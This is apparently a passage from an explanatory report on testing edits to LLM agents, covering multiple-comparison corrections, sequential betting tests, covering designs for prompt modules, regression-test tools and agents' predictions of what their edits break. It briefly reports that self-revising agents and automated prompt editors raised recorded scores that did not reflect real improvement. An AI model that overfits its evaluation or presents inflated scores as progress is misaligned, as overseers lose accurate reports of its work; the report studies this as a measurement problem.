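Suppose the shop tests twenty slices and the edit has affected none of them. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so the team should expect one. If the slices are independent, the chance of at least one is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

Holm's correction keeps this chance at 5%. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, applies the correction to every comparison, including those a user might prefer not to report.

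The correction makes real harm harder to detect. At a threshold of 0.05/20, each slice needs nearly 2,000 tasks instead of 1,040. If no task can serve two slices, each version has to run about 40,000. A team can run fewer tasks by using the ordinary threshold, then rerunning only the slices that appear to have fallen, on fresh tasks. The chance that any false alarm survives both rounds is about 5%. But a real fall also has to show up in both rounds, and with 80% power in each, that happens only 64% of the time.

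The same problem arises when a team tries one edit after another and keeps whatever raises the score. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) had a separate language model propose changes to the prompts of agents built on small models, and kept every change that raised the score on the same 40 problems. When no large improvement was available, this rule kept 13 to 21 edits per run, and 72–100% of them did not improve results on a separate set of problems.

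ZayxShawn's remedy treats the test as a series of bets. The team starts with a stake of 1 and ignores every task on which the two versions agree. It multiplies the stake by 1.5 when only the new version succeeds and by 0.5 when only the old one does, and keeps the edit if the stake reaches 20. If the edit is no better than the old version, the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, however often the team looks at the results. The team can also detect regressions by reversing the bets, so that the stake grows when only the old version succeeds. Eight broken tasks and no repaired ones would then be enough to flag a regression, because 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

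Zeng and colleagues found the same difficulty with stronger models and harder tasks. They wrote 100 skills for a coding agent and tested whether one run per task could identify the better of two skills. This method picked the better skill 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Models that read the full record of the run were right 45–49% of the time. When agents revised their own instructions over several rounds, the recorded scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but careful retesting showed that the true change was between −3.2 and +0.4 points.

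### Which combinations to test

An edit that is harmless in one version of an agent may do damage in another, and there can be many combinations to check. Lin and Liu calculate that the 10,000 skills available for OpenClaw form about 50 million pairs. Twenty modules form 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, but a team that edits one module has fewer to check, since only 19 pairs and 171 triples include it.

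Software testers reduce this work with covering designs, which try every pair of settings at least once without trying every full combination. Suppose the shop has rewritten three prompts. There are eight ways to combine the old and new versions, but four are enough:

| Configuration | Tone prompt | Refund prompt | Router prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | Old | Old |
| 2 | Old | New | New |
| 3 | New | Old | New |
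| 4 | New | New | Old |

Any two columns contain all four pairings of old and new. With twenty modules there are more than a million combinations, but eight configurations are enough to cover all four pairings for every two modules. The first configuration uses only old versions. Each module's new version then appears in four of the other seven, with a different set of four for each module. Any two of these sets overlap, so both modules are new together at least once. Neither set contains the other, so each module is also new at least once while the other is old. There are 35 such sets, so this method works for up to 35 modules.

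Testing pairs of settings is worthwhile if most faults involve only one or two settings. Mordahl's search of two configurable programs supports this, since three quarters of the configuration-dependent faults needed only one feature. The share was smaller in Abal and colleagues' hand-picked collection.

This evidence may not carry over to prompts. A piece of code reads only the variables it names, so most settings can't affect it, whereas a model reads every module in its context window. Some failures also come from many instructions at once, and testing instructions in pairs would miss them. In Eliav's essays, dozens of required words made it hard to keep to a word count, although almost any two of those rules would have been easy to follow together.

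Noise is another obstacle. A fault in ordinary code usually appears every time its conditions hold, so one run per configuration is enough, but an agent may need a thousand tasks in each of the eight configurations. Two new modules may also appear together in only one configuration, alongside several other new modules, so a drop in performance there doesn't show which pair caused it. Lin and Liu mention three options they haven't tried: using covering designs, testing random pairs, and favoring pairs whose modules are close in meaning.

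### Regression tests for prompts and whole agents

Lin and Liu propose four kinds of test for prompt modules:

- **Compositional consistency:** a module should behave about the same with the other modules present as it does alone.
- **Module-interaction regression:** when a team adds a module, it reruns the tests for all the existing ones.
- **Format-perturbation robustness:** changing headings, lists or the order of sections should not change what the agent does.
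- **Model-migration testing:** the team reruns its tests whenever it changes the model.

None of the four open-source agents they surveyed has any of these tests. Their experiment added a module and changed the formatting, but it used only one model, so it did not test migration. Compositional consistency is also hard to apply. For example, a refund prompt should produce different replies when combined with a tone prompt, so the team has to decide which differences count as faults.

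Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* tests the whole agent and can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, so a team doesn't pass an agent on too few trials. Suppose an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of its trials. After 50 or 100 trials, the confidence interval still extends below 85%, so the result is inconclusive, but after 200 trials the agent passes.

*AgentAssay* can save money by stopping a check as soon as the evidence is strong enough. In experiments with four models, this cut the average check from 100 trials to 22 and the cost from $0.29 to $0.06. But every agent passed every trial, which lets such a check finish with a pass in the fewest trials. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, Bhardwaj calculates an average of 52 trials instead of 109. The agents in the experiments were also very cheap to run. At the $5–15 per run that Bhardwaj gives for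 complex agents, 100 trials of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000–75,000.

The paper's detection rates don't show how many regressions a team would catch. It reports 86% for "behavioral fingerprints", which summarize each run's tool calls, steps and length as a short list of numbers, and 0% for pass-or-fail tests. But the success rate never fell, so there was no drop for the pass-or-fail tests to detect, and the paper leaves experiments with deliberate regressions for later. Because the experiments had no known change to detect, the 86% could include false alarms. The paper also reports a 94% detection rate using only stored records of earlier runs. But this method can't test an edit, as the paper's own theory explains, because no records of the edited agent exist until someone runs it.

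Ordinary code is much faster to test. Zhang and colleagues, who broke the layers of a food-ordering agent, can run their full set of code tests in 2.4 seconds, while a single live conversation takes a median of 73 seconds. They run the tests on every proposed change and block the change if any slice scores below its recorded baseline. They suggest running a tool like *AgentAssay* less often, to test behavior that depends on the model.

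### Can anyone predict what an edit will break?

If a team could predict which behaviors an edit would damage, it could test only those. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different Lin and Liu) tested predictions of this kind. An agent running on GPT-5.4 rewrote a coding agent's scaffold over ten rounds. With each edit, it listed the tasks it expected to fix and those it might break, and the researchers checked these lists against the next round's results on 89 tasks. The share of tasks solved rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

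| Prediction | Predictions that came true | Expected by chance | Actual changes that the agent predicted | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes | 33.7% | 6.5% | 51.4% | 10.6% |
| Regressions | 11.8% | 5.6% | 11.1% | 5.4% |

Over nine rounds of checks, the agent predicted 43 regressions, of which 5 occurred, and it missed 40 others. Random guessing would have produced two or three correct predictions, so the five may be due to luck.

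The agent's ability to predict fixes and its ability to predict regressions probably differ less than the researchers conclude. They describe the agent as good at foreseeing fixes and nearly blind to regressions, but their chance rates assume guesses among all 89 tasks, and only a failing task can be fixed. If about 30% of the tasks had room to improve, random guesses among those would be right about 22% of the time, not 6.5%. The same adjustment raises the chance rate for regressions only to about 8%, because most tasks were passing. By this estimate, both kinds of prediction came true about one and a half times as often as random guesses would. Many of the 45 regressions may also have been noise, which nobody could have predicted from the edit.

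There is less evidence about human engineers' predictions, and it is not encouraging. The designers of Nushi and colleagues' image captioner misjudged which component mattered most, and Anthropic's engineers tested the Claude Code length limit for weeks without noticing any harm. A team can use predictions to choose extra slices to test, but skipping a slice because nobody expects its results to change would be risky.
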